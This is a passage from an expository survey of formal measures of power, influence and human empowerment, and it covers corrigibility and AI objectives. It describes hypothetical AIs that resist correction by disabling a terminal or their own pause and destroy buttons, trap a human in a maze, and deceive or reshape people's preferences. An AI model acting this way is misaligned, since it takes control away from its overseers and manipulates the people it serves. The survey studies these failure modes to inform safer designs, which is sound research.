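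This can look like a flaw, since permanently converting someone doesn't seem to make a system weaker. Harris, who later tested POWER in simulations, accepts a similar result in replying to a reader who asked about an AI system that wants only to make paperclips. Harris expects such a system to build up POWER at first, then use it up pursuing its goal, until it has no other options left. On this view, POWER is like savings, which shrink when someone buys a house.

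The definition also fixes the distribution of goals, D. Turner and colleagues point out that the choice of D matters. If D rewards only one state, that state has the highest possible POWER, even if the agent can never leave it. The agent also keeps whichever goal it draws from D.

This matters when one applies POWER to a person whose preferences change. If D stays the same, converting Bob does not change his POWER as long as the same outcomes remain open to him, because the calculation never uses his actual preferences. If one instead adjusts D to fit his new preferences, his POWER might rise or fall even though his options are the same. It would rise if he now wanted things that were easier to get.

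### POWER in games

What one agent can achieve usually depends on what others do. Stavrianos and Turner extend the measure to such cases in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021). Their example is a team project in which each member has their own idea of a good result. A member can achieve almost anything if the teammates carry out every request, but very little if the teammates sabotage the work.

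They use what game theorists call a Bayesian game. Chance first gives each player a type, which determines what that player wants. The players then choose their actions independently, and each receives a reward that depends on everyone's actions and their own type. A strategy, σ, tells a player how to act for each type. The POWER of player i is

POWER(i, σ) = E[max f_i(t_i, a_i, σ₋ᵢ)],

where f_i is the expected reward of player i, who has type t_i and takes action a_i while the others follow their strategies σ₋ᵢ. The maximum is over the player's own actions, and E averages over the player's possible types. In words, it is the best the player could do against the others' present strategies, averaged over the goals the player might have.

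Their main result concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number c, so that one player's gain is another's loss. In these games,

POWER(1, σ) + … + POWER(n, σ) ≥ c.

The two sides are equal exactly when σ is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing strategy alone. This is because each player's POWER is at least the reward their current strategy earns, and those rewards add up to c. A player's POWER exceeds that reward only if the player could earn more by changing strategy alone.

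For example, suppose two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins 1 point if the sides match, and the second wins 1 point if they differ, so c = 1. If both always show heads, the first player has a POWER of 1 because it is already winning, and the second also has a POWER of 1 because it could win by switching to tails, so the total is 2. If both instead choose sides at random, neither can expect more than 1/2 point, so each has a POWER of 1/2 and the total falls to 1.

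Total POWER tends to fall as players improve, because each player's mistakes give the others opportunities. Stavrianos sees this as a general principle of power-scarcity, in which one agent's gain in POWER tends to reduce another's. The theorem supports this only for games where the players' interests are directly opposed. Stavrianos suspects that total POWER can reach its maximum when all players want the same thing.

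Multi-agent POWER counts a restriction on a person's options as a loss to that person. If a teammate hides the only laptop, the other members can achieve less, so their POWER falls. The measure does not count one player's ability to change how another acts, because the calculation holds everyone else's strategy fixed. One of Harris's readers gave an example of what this can leave out. A buyer and a seller would both accept any price for a used car between $5,000 and $10,000. If the buyer publicly and credibly commits to paying no more than $5,000, the seller's best response is to accept that price. The buyer gains by giving up options, because the commitment changes what the seller will do.

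Players also can't change each other's preferences, since chance determines everyone's type before the game begins. If someone did change them, the measure could be misleading. Suppose a canteen serves only tea, and a worker is equally likely to want tea or coffee. The drink she wants is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0, so her POWER is 1/2. The canteen then persuades her to want tea every day. Recalculated with her new preferences, her POWER is 1, the highest possible score, even though she still can't get coffee.

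*Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT* proposes a companion measure of how much a player affects any chosen numerical quantity in a game. If a model included how strongly the worker wants tea, a researcher could measure the canteen's effect on that desire directly. But the researcher would have to know in advance which quantity to choose.

### A human and an AI in a maze

Harris first tested POWER with a single agent on simple grids. An agent in the middle of a three-by-three grid has more POWER than one in a corner, because it has more possible next moves and is closer to the rest of the grid. In a maze, a short-sighted agent has about equal POWER at every junction, while a far-sighted agent has the most POWER near the center.

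Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, then put two agents in a maze, one standing for a human and the other for a much faster-learning AI. They draw a reward function for each. The human first learns the best policy for a world in which the AI does not yet pursue any goal. They freeze this policy, and the AI learns the best policy for its own goal against it. The human's POWER in state s is

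POWER_H(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V_H(s | π_H, π_A) − R_H(s)],

where V_H is the reward that the human's frozen policy π_H earns once the AI follows its own policy π_A, and E averages over the reward functions of both. The AI's POWER has the same form with the roles swapped. The two numbers don't mean quite the same thing, because the AI's policy is the best available to it and the human's no longer is. Gladstone AI, the company behind these experiments, released its software as POWERplay so that others could run similar ones.

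The maze has 31 cells, and the two agents' goals are statistically unrelated. For every combination of positions, Harris and Suo calculated both agents' POWER, then measured how the two were correlated:

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, so positions that are good for the AI tend to be bad for the human, even though their goals are unrelated. For example, a short-sighted human at one junction has a POWER of 0.680 when the AI is in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI is at another junction, where it has more ways to move.

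This happens even when the agents can walk through each other, because each agent's reward depends on where both of them are. The human therefore also has preferences about the AI's position, and the more places the AI might go next, the less the human's move determines the result. If each agent cared only about its own position, two agents that could not block each other would have no reason to conflict. The negative correlations in the left column therefore reflect the choice of goals as much as the maze.

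When the agents cannot share a cell, they can block each other. Short-sighted agents both lose POWER by standing side by side, so their interests overlap a little more than when they can share a cell. For far-sighted agents, blocking makes the conflict worse. The AI's POWER is highest when the human is in a dead-end corridor and the AI is two steps from where it can block the exit. The human's POWER is much lower in this position than in others. This pattern appears fairly suddenly once γ is above about 0.9.

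Harris relates this result to the car buyer's commitment. To trap the human, the AI has to stand at the mouth of the corridor, which limits its own movement. It has more POWER when it can block the exit but has not yet done so. So here, unlike in the simultaneous games, control over another agent's menu raises the controlling agent's POWER.

But the AI's POWER rises only because some of its possible goals depend on where the human is. If all its possible goals concerned its own position, it would gain little from trapping someone, and its ability to do so would barely raise its POWER. Neither agent can change what the other wants, but the AI's POWER also includes some control over the human's actions, because the human's frozen policy responds to the AI's position, which the AI can exploit.

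A person can have high POWER while someone else makes the important choices, if the two have the same goals. In an earlier experiment on a three-by-three grid, an AI and a human had identical goals, and the human had slightly more POWER when the AI was in the center and the human in a corner (0.921) than when their positions were reversed (0.914). The AI was better at achieving those goals, so its freedom of movement was worth more to the human than the human's own. If the AI had changed the human's goals to match its own, a calculation based on the new goals would give the same high figure.

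In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis warn that if designers train a team of AI agents only to do well at a shared task, one agent may become able to ruin everyone's reward, whether through failure or ill intent. They argue for explicitly discouraging such concentrations of power during training. This approach counts an agent's control over how well others do, regardless of what that agent wants. But it measures the damage by the task reward, so it would not count a change in what the others value unless it made them do worse at the task.

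### How far one agent can rewrite another

Turner's *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (2021) directly measures one agent's control over how another will behave. An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it. The post offers a way to quantify one aspect of corrigibility, but does not claim to solve the problem of making systems corrigible.

The model is a game between a human and an AI in which actions can change the players' policies as well as the state of the world. For example, the human might type a new policy for the AI into a terminal, and the AI might disable the terminal first. The corrigibility of the AI's present policy is

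max I(π_H at time t; π_AI at time n),

where n is a later time. I stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. The maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to the policies that the human is mentally capable of following. Turner adapted the formula from empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how strongly an agent's actions determine its future states.

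If the human can reliably install any of eight policies, the AI's corrigibility is 3 bits, since 2³ = 8. If the AI disables the terminal before the human can use it, corrigibility is zero because the human's choices no longer make a difference. It is also zero if the AI manipulates the human into installing the same policy whatever the human set out to do. Turner argues that honest persuasion need not reduce corrigibility, because the human could still decide to ignore the argument.

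The measure does not reflect whether the AI becomes what the human intended. An AI that always adopted the opposite of the requested policy could score the full 3 bits, because its later policy would still depend on the request. An AI that killed the human immediately before accepting the new policy could also score the full 3 bits. Turner therefore warns against having a capable AI maximize the measure.

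Since the model lets actions change the human's policy too, one can swap the roles:

max I(π_AI at time t; π_H at time n).

This measures how far the AI's choice of policy can determine the human's later behavior. If a system can reliably make Bob either a conspiracy theorist or a skeptic, and the two behave differently, the value is 1 bit. If Bob would behave the same whatever the system did, the value is zero. A high value can reflect Bob's openness to influence as much as the system's skill. A teacher who could get a student to take up any of eight subjects would control 3 bits of the student's later policy, as would a manipulator with eight possible schemes that each led to different behavior.

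The reversed measure counts control over the rule by which people act, not just over a single action. It doesn't count control over which options they have. If Bob's rule is to read the local paper whenever he can, and the system blocks the paper's website, he can't read it there but his rule stays the same. The measure counts a change in preferences only if it changes behavior. If Bob votes for a party because he fears losing his job, and the system later makes him a sincere supporter, he may still follow the same rule as before, in which case the measure wouldn't count the change.

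More recent work tries to build corrigible systems instead of measuring how corrigible they are. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) describes a way to turn nearly any goal into one under which an AI accepts changes that people request through designated channels. At each step, the AI pursues the reward it would expect if it could prevent such changes without giving up any reward, so it gains nothing by actually preventing them. The method produced corrigible behavior in grid worlds and, through prompts, in language models. It protects people's ability to change the AI, but it doesn't address whether the AI has changed the people who make the requests.

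### Voters who sway other voters

Political scientists also measure power, usually by how often a vote could change a group's decision. Most of these measures start from the votes people cast and leave out how people decided to cast them. In 1982, Hoede and Bakker proposed an index that includes voters' influence on one another. Rusinowska and de Swart (2007) describe and analyze it in *On some properties of the Hoede-Bakker index*.

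Each of n voters has an inclination, yes or no. Influence then turns these inclinations into votes, which may differ from them, and a rule turns the votes into a group decision. The index for voter k is

HB(k) = (1/2^(n−1)) · Σ gd(Bi),

where i is a list of everyone's inclinations, B turns it into a list of votes, and gd is +1 if the group decides yes and −1 if it decides no. The sum covers the 2^(n−1) lists in which voter k is inclined toward yes. Hoede and Bakker require that reversing every inclination reverse the decision, and that additional inclinations toward yes never turn a yes into a no. If all lists are equally likely, the index is the share of cases in which the group follows voter k's inclination, minus the share in which it does not.

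Consider a committee of three that decides by majority. Without any influence, a voter who is inclined toward yes loses only if both of the others are inclined toward no, which happens in one case out of four. The index is therefore (3 − 1)/4 = 1/2 for everyone. Now suppose that the second voter always votes the way the first is inclined. Together they form a majority, so the first voter always wins. The other two find the decision matching their own inclinations only half of the time, by coincidence:

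| | No influence | Second voter follows the first |
|---|---|---|
| First voter | 1/2 | 1 |
| Second voter | 1/2 | 0 |
| Third voter | 1/2 | 0 |

Rusinowska and de Swart give the example of a family that approves a proposal only if both parents vote for it. The father always votes the way the mother is inclined, and the child follows the parents when they agree. The rules seem to give the parents equal power, but the mother's index is 1 and the father's is 0, so Rusinowska and de Swart call her a hidden dictator. Her influence over the child adds nothing to her score because the family ignores the child's vote.

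The index thus counts control over other people's actions when it changes the group's decision. The menu stays fixed at yes or no. Inclinations serve as fixed preferences, and the index detects influence from the difference between these inclinations and what people actually do.

That difference disappears if the first committee member changes what the second wants, so that the second comes to share every inclination of the first. Nobody then votes against their own inclination, so the formula gives each of the three voters 1/2, as if their inclinations were independent. If we instead count only the combinations of inclinations that now occur, the first two voters always agree and always win, so both score 1. Either way, the first two voters get equal scores, so the index does not detect the first voter's influence as it does when the second gives in to pressure.

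### How far a platform can move its users

Researchers call a prediction performative if it can change what it predicts. For example, if a traffic app predicts a jam on one road, drivers may take another, and the jam may never form. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses traffic to illustrate a measure of power based on this effect. In this example, the measure is how much an app could change traffic by changing the predictions it publishes.

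Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, introduced the measure to help regulators assess digital platforms. For a group U of people who deal with a firm, they define performative power as

P = sup (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is some data about person u as things are now, and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f instead. The formula measures how far apart the two are, averages this over everyone in U, and takes the largest value (sup, or supremum) over all the actions available to the firm. For instance, z(u) might be the hours per week that person u watches radical videos. If a change to the recommendations could add two hours for half of the viewers and leave the others unchanged, the platform's performative power would be at least one hour.

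A regulator doesn't need to know the firm's goal or whether the firm is pursuing it successfully. The effect of any single action gives a lower limit on P. The distance for each person is never negative, so opposite shifts do not cancel out, although they could under Kanwal and Tran's cap on average influence.

The measure also limits how much a firm can gain by changing people. Hardt and colleagues distinguish learning, in which a firm fits its predictions to people as they are, from steering, in which it moves people toward behavior that is easier to predict or earns it more. Let PR be the average prediction error after the firm puts a model to use. The best model found by learning alone then satisfies

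PR(learning) ≤ PR(steering) + 4LP,

where L is the most that the error can change per unit of change in the data. If P is close to zero, steering has almost no advantage. This makes the worry about recommenders more precise: how much they could gain in accuracy by making people predictable depends on how far they can move them.

Hardt and colleagues also study a model in which people adapt to a firm's decisions, as when video creators change their videos to rank higher. People adapt only as much as the service is worth to them over their alternatives. A monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each person has the most performative power. When two firms offer equally good services, each firm's performative power can fall to zero.

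Competition may offer less protection against a firm that changes what people want. The model assumes that the value people place on the service stays fixed. If a chatbot led its users to prefer it to their friends or to other chatbots, they would value it more relative to those alternatives. That would raise the limit on the chatbot's power, even if the alternatives still existed.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured performative power in online search, starting from a European antitrust case. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros because Google had favored its own shopping service in search results, moving rival price-comparison sites down the page and displaying its own service in prominent boxes. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

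More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results as they went about their usual searches. Over five months, this produced data on about 57,000 searches. On Google, the first result lost clicks as follows:

| Change to the page | Fall in clicks on the first result |
|---|---|
| Moved down one place | 42% |
| Moved down two places | more than 50% |
| Moved down, with ads or shopping boxes added | 66% |

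Moving a result had an even larger effect on Bing, though this estimate is less certain because participants rarely used Bing. The study had few participants, but it assigned an arrangement to each search at random, so the differences can be attributed to the arrangement. They are lower limits on the effect Google could have, since it could make much larger changes than the study did.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues observe that if stable preferences alone determined clicks, rearranging the search results would have no effect. The experiment measured control over people's actions through the way a menu is presented, which does not mean that it changed anyone's preferences in the sense of θ. Someone who wants cheap running shoes presumably wants the same shoes after a shop moves down the page, but is less likely to notice the shop or may trust the search engine's order.

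Performative power can also count control over preferences, because the investigator chooses what z records. If z is how people score a fixed set of outcomes, P measures how much the firm could change those scores. In the ChatGPT trial by Shi and colleagues, the share of people who would choose an AI for personal conversations rose about 13 percentage points in the personal group relative to the impersonal one. If a company could steer its users' conversations as effectively as the researchers did, its performative power over this stated preference would be roughly 0.13, on a scale where 1 means everyone's answer changes.

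That figure would not distinguish changes in what people want from changes in what they believe about AI. It also uses the firm's present conduct as the baseline, so it measures how much the firm could still change people's wants or beliefs, but not how much it already has.

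## Measuring the power a person keeps

Performative power measures how far a firm could change its users. One can also measure how much those users can still do for themselves, and design an AI system to protect or increase that. Such a system would remove obstacles and let the person choose, rather than try to satisfy their current wants. This is attractive because it is hard to decide which Bob should judge, and natural Bob and influenced Bob both have a use for a wide range of options.

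Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that people need this kind of protection even from systems that faithfully do what people intend. In their account, people form intentions partly in response to the system, and a system that optimizes to fulfill those intentions will converge on changing them. People can lose options and the ability to act later this way, even if the system never seeks power. Mitelut and colleagues conclude that designers must evaluate and limit effects on agency separately from everything else the system optimizes, since agency should not depend on what someone intends.

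The claim that systems will converge on changing intentions is stronger than the formal models support. Under real-time reward, converting Bob increases the system's total reward only if he ends up more satisfied and the horizon is long enough. But the case for a separate measure requires only that systems sometimes change intentions.

### Empowerment

The best-known measure comes from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who introduced it in 2005. As Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, define it, an agent's empowerment in the present state is

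max I(the next n actions; the state n steps later),

where I is mutual information and the maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to the actions.

Suppose a woman stands in a corridor with doors to four rooms and has time to try one. If every door opens, her choice has four possible results, and her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two doors are locked, trying either one leaves her in the corridor, so there are three possible results and her empowerment is 1.58 bits. If every door opens but leads to a random room, she could still end up in any of the four, but her empowerment is zero because her choice makes no difference. Her control can also be partial. Suppose an elevator has two buttons, and each takes her to the right floor nine times out of ten and otherwise to the other floor. Her empowerment is then 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if the buttons always worked.

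Her wishes appear nowhere in this calculation. If someone persuades her to want only the third room, she still has 2 bits.

### Assistants that give people more control

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a method for training assistants and tested it with real users. In one illustration, a robot chooses which doors to open so that a person can reach more places, without guessing where the person wants to go. Exact empowerment takes too much computation, so Du and colleagues instead measured how widely the final states vary when the person acts at random. Their assistant did not outperform one that knew the person's goal, but they consider it useful when the goal is hard to infer.

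*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to more complex settings. Myers and colleagues replace the maximum in the definition with the person's actual behavior, which gives what they call effective empowerment:

E[Σ γᵗ I(the person's action at step t; a later state)].

They train neural networks to estimate this from experience, and the assistant then learns to maximize it. In the cooking game Overcooked, with a simulated partner that imitates human play, their assistant scored higher than three alternatives:

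| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the partner's reward | Method from AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The two trained alternatives did no better than the random assistant in most cases, so the random assistant is the more informative comparison. Effective empowerment beat it by 21 to 40 percent.

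Myers and colleagues also prove a link between empowerment and reward. For a sufficiently far-sighted measure,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) · (the person's average reward),

where β measures how consistently the person picks good actions. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees a certain level of reward. But the average is over all possible reward functions, on the assumption that they are equally likely, so the theorem promises nothing about the goal that a particular person has. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and afterward has far fewer choices of vacation. An assistant that maximized the family's options might try to stop them.

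Effective empowerment can also detect a loss of control that the original measure doesn't, when someone else changes what a person wants. If the woman in the corridor uses all four doors equally often, she has 2 bits. If someone persuades her always to take the third door, her action no longer varies and her effective empowerment falls to zero, though every door still opens. But it also falls to zero if she makes up her own mind always to take that door, and an assistant could raise her score by keeping her undecided.

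Ellis and colleagues applied the approach to language models that help people write code. They reason that programmers have little influence over the result while typing routine code, because what comes next is predictable. Their method, Empower, uses programs people have already written to train an assistant to continue code only as far as it is predictable. Each training example is the longest continuation to which an existing language model assigns a probability above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the first three words have a combined probability of 0.77 and all four have 0.23. The assistant therefore learns to suggest three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

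In a study of 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78 percent of the time. It made 38 percent fewer suggestions, people accepted them 31 percent more often, and they later deleted 26 percent less of what they had accepted. In tests with a simulated programmer, training with Empower nearly tripled the success rate on hard problems compared with ordinary fine-tuning. These are good results for an assistant meant to stop at the right point, but they measure usefulness and approval, not how many options people had.

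Empower gives the assistant no reason to change what programmers want, because the programs in its training data are already finished. The assistant could still do so as a side effect. If it always offers the most conventional next step, it may lead people toward conventional designs.

All these methods also need someone to decide whose empowerment counts. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant trained to help one user can take control away from a bystander. The bystander's actions led to a variety of future states when the assistant was absent, but they all led to the same state when it was present.

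### How many goals a person could reach

Empowerment doesn't mention goals at all, which makes it hard to interpret as power. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure based on the goals a person could achieve. A goal is a set of states that the person might want the world to be in. For each goal g, let V(g) be the probability that the person would reach it if they pursued it. The person's power in the present state, in bits, is

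W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ,

where the sum covers every goal on a list of possible human goals.

A person who can reach any of eight goals with certainty has 3 bits of power. Heitzig and Potham set ζ to 2 so that reliable options count for more. Two certain goals then give 1 bit, while four goals that each succeed half of the time give 0 bits. Like POWER, the measure covers many possible goals, but it uses how well the person is likely to do instead of the best possible performance.

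That performance depends on a model of imperfect human choice. With some probability the person acts out of habit. Otherwise they tend to choose better actions, but only as consistently as a parameter β allows. Suppose each item on a menu of k items fulfills a different goal. A person without habits picks the right one with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), and with β = 3 the results are:

| Menu size | Chance of picking the right item | Power W | Empowerment |
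|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |

An AI that maximized empowerment would keep adding items, while one that maximized W would stop at about 19. The same model gives the AI a reason to ask for confirmation. In an example from *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), a person makes a mistake one time in ten and values a result 1 percent less for each step of delay. If the AI obeys at once, the discounted chance of getting the intended result is 0.891. Asking once raises it to 0.964, but asking twice raises it only to 0.958. The 2025 version recommended asking twice because it left out part of the loss from delay.

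Heitzig and Potham also assume that people expect the worst from an AI unless it has committed itself. The AI can therefore increase people's power by making binding promises, such as labeling its buttons and then doing what the labels say.

To combine the power of many people, they have the AI minimize

(Σ 2^(−ξW))^η,

summed over people and then, with discounting, over time. Someone with very little power adds a lot to this total, and someone with great power adds almost nothing. They set ξ to 1 in 2025 to protect a person's last choice between two things. If two people have 1 bit each, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. Taking away one person's only choice raises that person's term to 1, so the total exceeds 1 however much the other gains.

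But this protects a person only against a single beneficiary. With three people at 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. Taking one person's choice away and raising the other two to 3 bits lowers the sum to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, which counts as an improvement. The 2026 paper proves that the protection holds against k beneficiaries who start with 1 bit each if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against a billion others would require a ξ of about 30.

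In a small grid world, Heitzig and Potham trained a robot on this objective alone. A locked door stood between a simulated human and a goal that the robot did not know. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

### What the measure allows an AI to change

Since every goal on the list has the same weight, an AI can't increase W just by persuading people to want what is easy to get. The canteen that talked a worker into wanting tea would neither raise nor lower W by doing so. The calculation doesn't use people's actual goals, so an AI can change them freely as long as the same goals on the list stay within reach. When the AI plans ahead, it also draws people's possible goals at random, as if they could change at any moment. This gives it a reason to keep alternatives open for people who change their minds, but no reason to avoid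 influencing what they want.

A designer could include states of mind in the list of possible goals. If remaining a skeptic is one of Bob's possible goals, permanently converting him makes that goal unreachable and lowers his power. But in choosing the goals, the designer has to make some of the judgments that the approach was supposed to avoid.

Heitzig and Potham (2026) suggest a compromise in which the AI gradually learns which goals a person is likely to have and gives those goals more weight. The AI would then be more useful, because it would stop working to provide options that nobody wants. But it would again have an incentive to change what people want, since the canteen could raise the worker's measured power by persuading her to want tea.

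The measure can also favor deceiving people. Heitzig and Potham imagine two people who each either cooperate or defect. Each has a 3/4 chance of reaching their goal if both cooperate and 1/6 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that person's chance is 1/3 and the other's is 1. Each does best by doing the opposite of what they expect from the other, so if their expectations are accurate, one cooperates and the other defects. If an AI makes each falsely expect the other to defect, both cooperate, and the sum that the AI minimizes falls from 10 to about 3.6 (with ζ = 2 and ξ = η = 1). Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for false beliefs about other people. But they note that the deception occurs only where it increases total power, and they leave open whether it is undesirable.

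Protecting future power can also mean restricting present choices. In another example, an AI can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill adds an option, but if the person already has about 100 goals within reach and the AI discounts the future by 1 percent per step, it withholds the pill unless the chance that the person takes it is below about one in a million per step. An AI that protects people's power may also resist their attempts to control it. It usually lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because they would permanently lose its help. If it considers itself helpful enough, it may disable the pause button too.

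### Had the person wanted something else

One response is to make human control over the AI its objective. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes AI models whose overriding goal is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them. Max Harms has also sketched a formula for this goal, which includes a term for changes in people's values.

Harms measures people's power by how much better things go, by their own values, when they act on those values than when they act on randomly chosen ones. For example, a queen values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favorite dish 90 percent of the time and each of the others 5 percent of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70 percent of the time and otherwise bring one of the other dishes. Her average meal is worth 44.5. If she ordered according to random values, it would be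 worth 13.3, so her power is about 31. If her servants never made mistakes, her power would be about 57.

If the servants ignore her orders, read her true wishes from her face and always bring her favorite, she eats better than ever, but her power is zero. In both halves of the comparison, Harms has her face show the random values, so only her orders can make a difference. The measure therefore separates having power from being satisfied, which none of the reward-based objectives does.

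The full measure averages power over many values that the queen might have had. Harms fixes their probabilities in advance, with simpler values more likely. If the calculation used her real probabilities instead, an AI could raise her measured power by making her values more random. With fixed probabilities, it gains nothing directly by changing what she values, but it also has no reason to avoid doing so. Harms therefore multiplies two terms:

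(increase in power compared with no action) × (similarity of values to the no-action baseline).

Similarity is 1 if the AI leaves the probabilities of her values as they would have been without it, and approaches 0 as they diverge. This is the only proposal here that explicitly penalizes changing a person's values. But because the score multiplies similarity by the gain in power, a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty. An AI that adds 60 points of power with a similarity of 0.5 scores 30, while one that adds 20 points and leaves her values alone scores 20.

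The similarity term has the weaknesses of any no-action baseline. Harms points out that the term would discourage an AI from discussing the history of philosophy with someone who might learn from the discussion, and might even lead the AI to undo what the person learned. It could also keep the AI from protecting people against manipulation by others, since that manipulation would have succeeded without the AI.

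Harms later found that the subtraction in the first term causes a worse problem. The formula adds to the AI's score when things go well even though the queen's order does not match the values on her face, and subtracts the value of what happens when the two do match. A powerful AI could tell these cases apart and would score highest by obeying mismatched orders, which mostly exist only in the calculation, and by making the world terrible by most possible values whenever the order and the values match, as they normally do. Harms discarded the formula but still considers corrigibility a promising goal.

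### Power over one's own preferences

Kanwal and Tran want the measure of a person's power to include what happens in the person's mind, rather than adding a penalty to a measure of external options. One of their five requirements for a policy is that the less certain a system is about someone's preferences, the more it should favor keeping that person's options open. They argue that counting control over external states is not enough, because the system also affects the person's beliefs, b, and preferences, θ. In their view, the system must also avoid making people less able to reconsider what they believe or value.

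Bob's example illustrates why this matters. The outside world has only one state, so Bob's ordinary empowerment is zero whatever the system does. One could extend the definition by measuring how strongly his actions determine his later preferences as well:

max I(Bob's actions; the later world state, θ and b).

If Bob decides whether the system shows him conspiracy theories, he controls which of two preference states comes next, so he has 1 bit of power. If the system converts him regardless of what he does, he has 0 bits. This measure is close to Ammann's test of legitimate change, which is based on how far people determine the change themselves.

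But the extended measure would also give a high score to people who are easy to change. Someone who could take on any of eight worldviews by choosing what to read would have 3 bits, while someone whose convictions survived any reading would have none. Most people would not call the second person powerless. Kanwal and Tran do not say whether firm convictions count as a loss of flexibility, and flexibility is the only one of their five requirements without a formula. They also do not say how uncertain the system must be before it puts the person's options ahead of its best estimate of what the person wants.

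That last gap matters because the system can affect its own uncertainty. If a recommender makes its users more predictable, its uncertainty about their preferences falls, which weakens the requirement to keep their options open. The separate limit on influence would then have to prevent this.

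## One example put through the measures

POWER, empowerment and the other measures are hard to compare because each comes with its own examples. The following example is not from the literature and is small enough to work out by hand. A woman is about to move permanently to one of three towns, A, B or C. She likes C best, then A, then B. She uses an AI relocation service, whose possible goals concern only which town she ends up in.

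The AI can have three degrees of control. With none, it has no effect on her choice. With control of the menu, it decides which two towns she can find a home in, and she picks one of them. With control of her ranking as well, it can first change which towns she likes best. With rewards drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 as before, an agent that can reach k lasting outcomes has a POWER of k/(k + 1). This gives:

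| AI's control | Towns the AI can get her to | AI's POWER | Towns she can choose | Her POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | C | 1/2 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Menu | A or C | 2/3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Menu and ranking | A, B or C | 3/4 | 2 | 2/3 |

An AI that controls only the menu can get her to C by offering it, or to A by withholding C. It can't get her to B, because she prefers whatever else is on offer. An AI that can also change her ranking can make B her favorite. Her own figures assume that the AI withholds the same town regardless of what she wants.

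Her POWER falls when she loses a town but doesn't change when the AI takes over her ranking. No measure calculated from her menu alone could change at that step, since she has the same two towns before and after it. Her empowerment, for instance, falls from 1.58 bits to 1 when she loses the town and then stays there. By these figures, the AI gains power over where she lives when it takes over her ranking, and she loses none.

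Control over her ranking lets the AI decide the result completely, but it adds only 1/12 to the AI's POWER, half as much as control over the menu adds. The AI's POWER also depends on what the AI knows. If the AI controls the menu but doesn't know how she ranks the towns, the best it can do is withhold the town it likes least and accept an even chance of the other two. Its POWER is then 5/8, the average of 3/4 for its favorite town and 1/2 for its second choice. Learning her ranking raises its POWER to 2/3.

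### Judging the result by her starting goal

To register the change in her ranking, a measure has to distinguish the goal she starts with from the goal she chooses by. Let R₀ be her starting goal, R₁ her goal when she chooses, and M the menu. Her POWER is the average of the best that M offers by her starting goal:

E[max R₀(x), over the towns x in M].

An alternative is to let her choose by R₁ and then score the result by R₀:

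E[R₀(the town in M that R₁ ranks highest)].

Her goal doesn't change in the first two stages, so the two formulas agree there and the scores are still 3/4 and 2/3. At the third stage, suppose the AI always steers her to B, whatever she wanted at the start. Judged by her starting goal, B is then worth 1/2 on average, the same as a random draw. The score therefore falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and control over her ranking now counts as a loss.

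The loss depends on how reliably the AI can persuade her. If it offers A and B and succeeds with probability p, she otherwise picks the better of the two by her starting goal, and her score is

(1 − p) · 2/3 + p · 1/2 = 2/3 − p/6.

An AI that succeeds half of the time leaves her with about 0.58.

The score also depends on how the AI uses its control. Suppose it finds out which town she wanted at the start, offers it, and makes sure that she still wants it when she chooses. She then scores 3/4, the same as if she had been left alone, although the AI could have sent her anywhere. The starting-goal score measures how well her original wishes are met, not whether she is in charge. Harms's measure separates the two. In the example of the queen whose servants read her wishes from her face, it gives her no power even if she eats well.

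### What the correction costs

Under the starting-goal score, any change of mind can count as a loss, including changes people welcome. Suppose she starts out valuing C at 0.9, A at 0.6 and B at 0.3. Then she learns that the water in C is polluted, and she chooses A. By her starting goal, she is 0.3 worse off, though most people would say the information helped her. The designer can fix this case by using the values her original wants would imply if her beliefs were accurate. If she would have valued C at only 0.2 had she known about the water, choosing A over C is a gain of 0.4.

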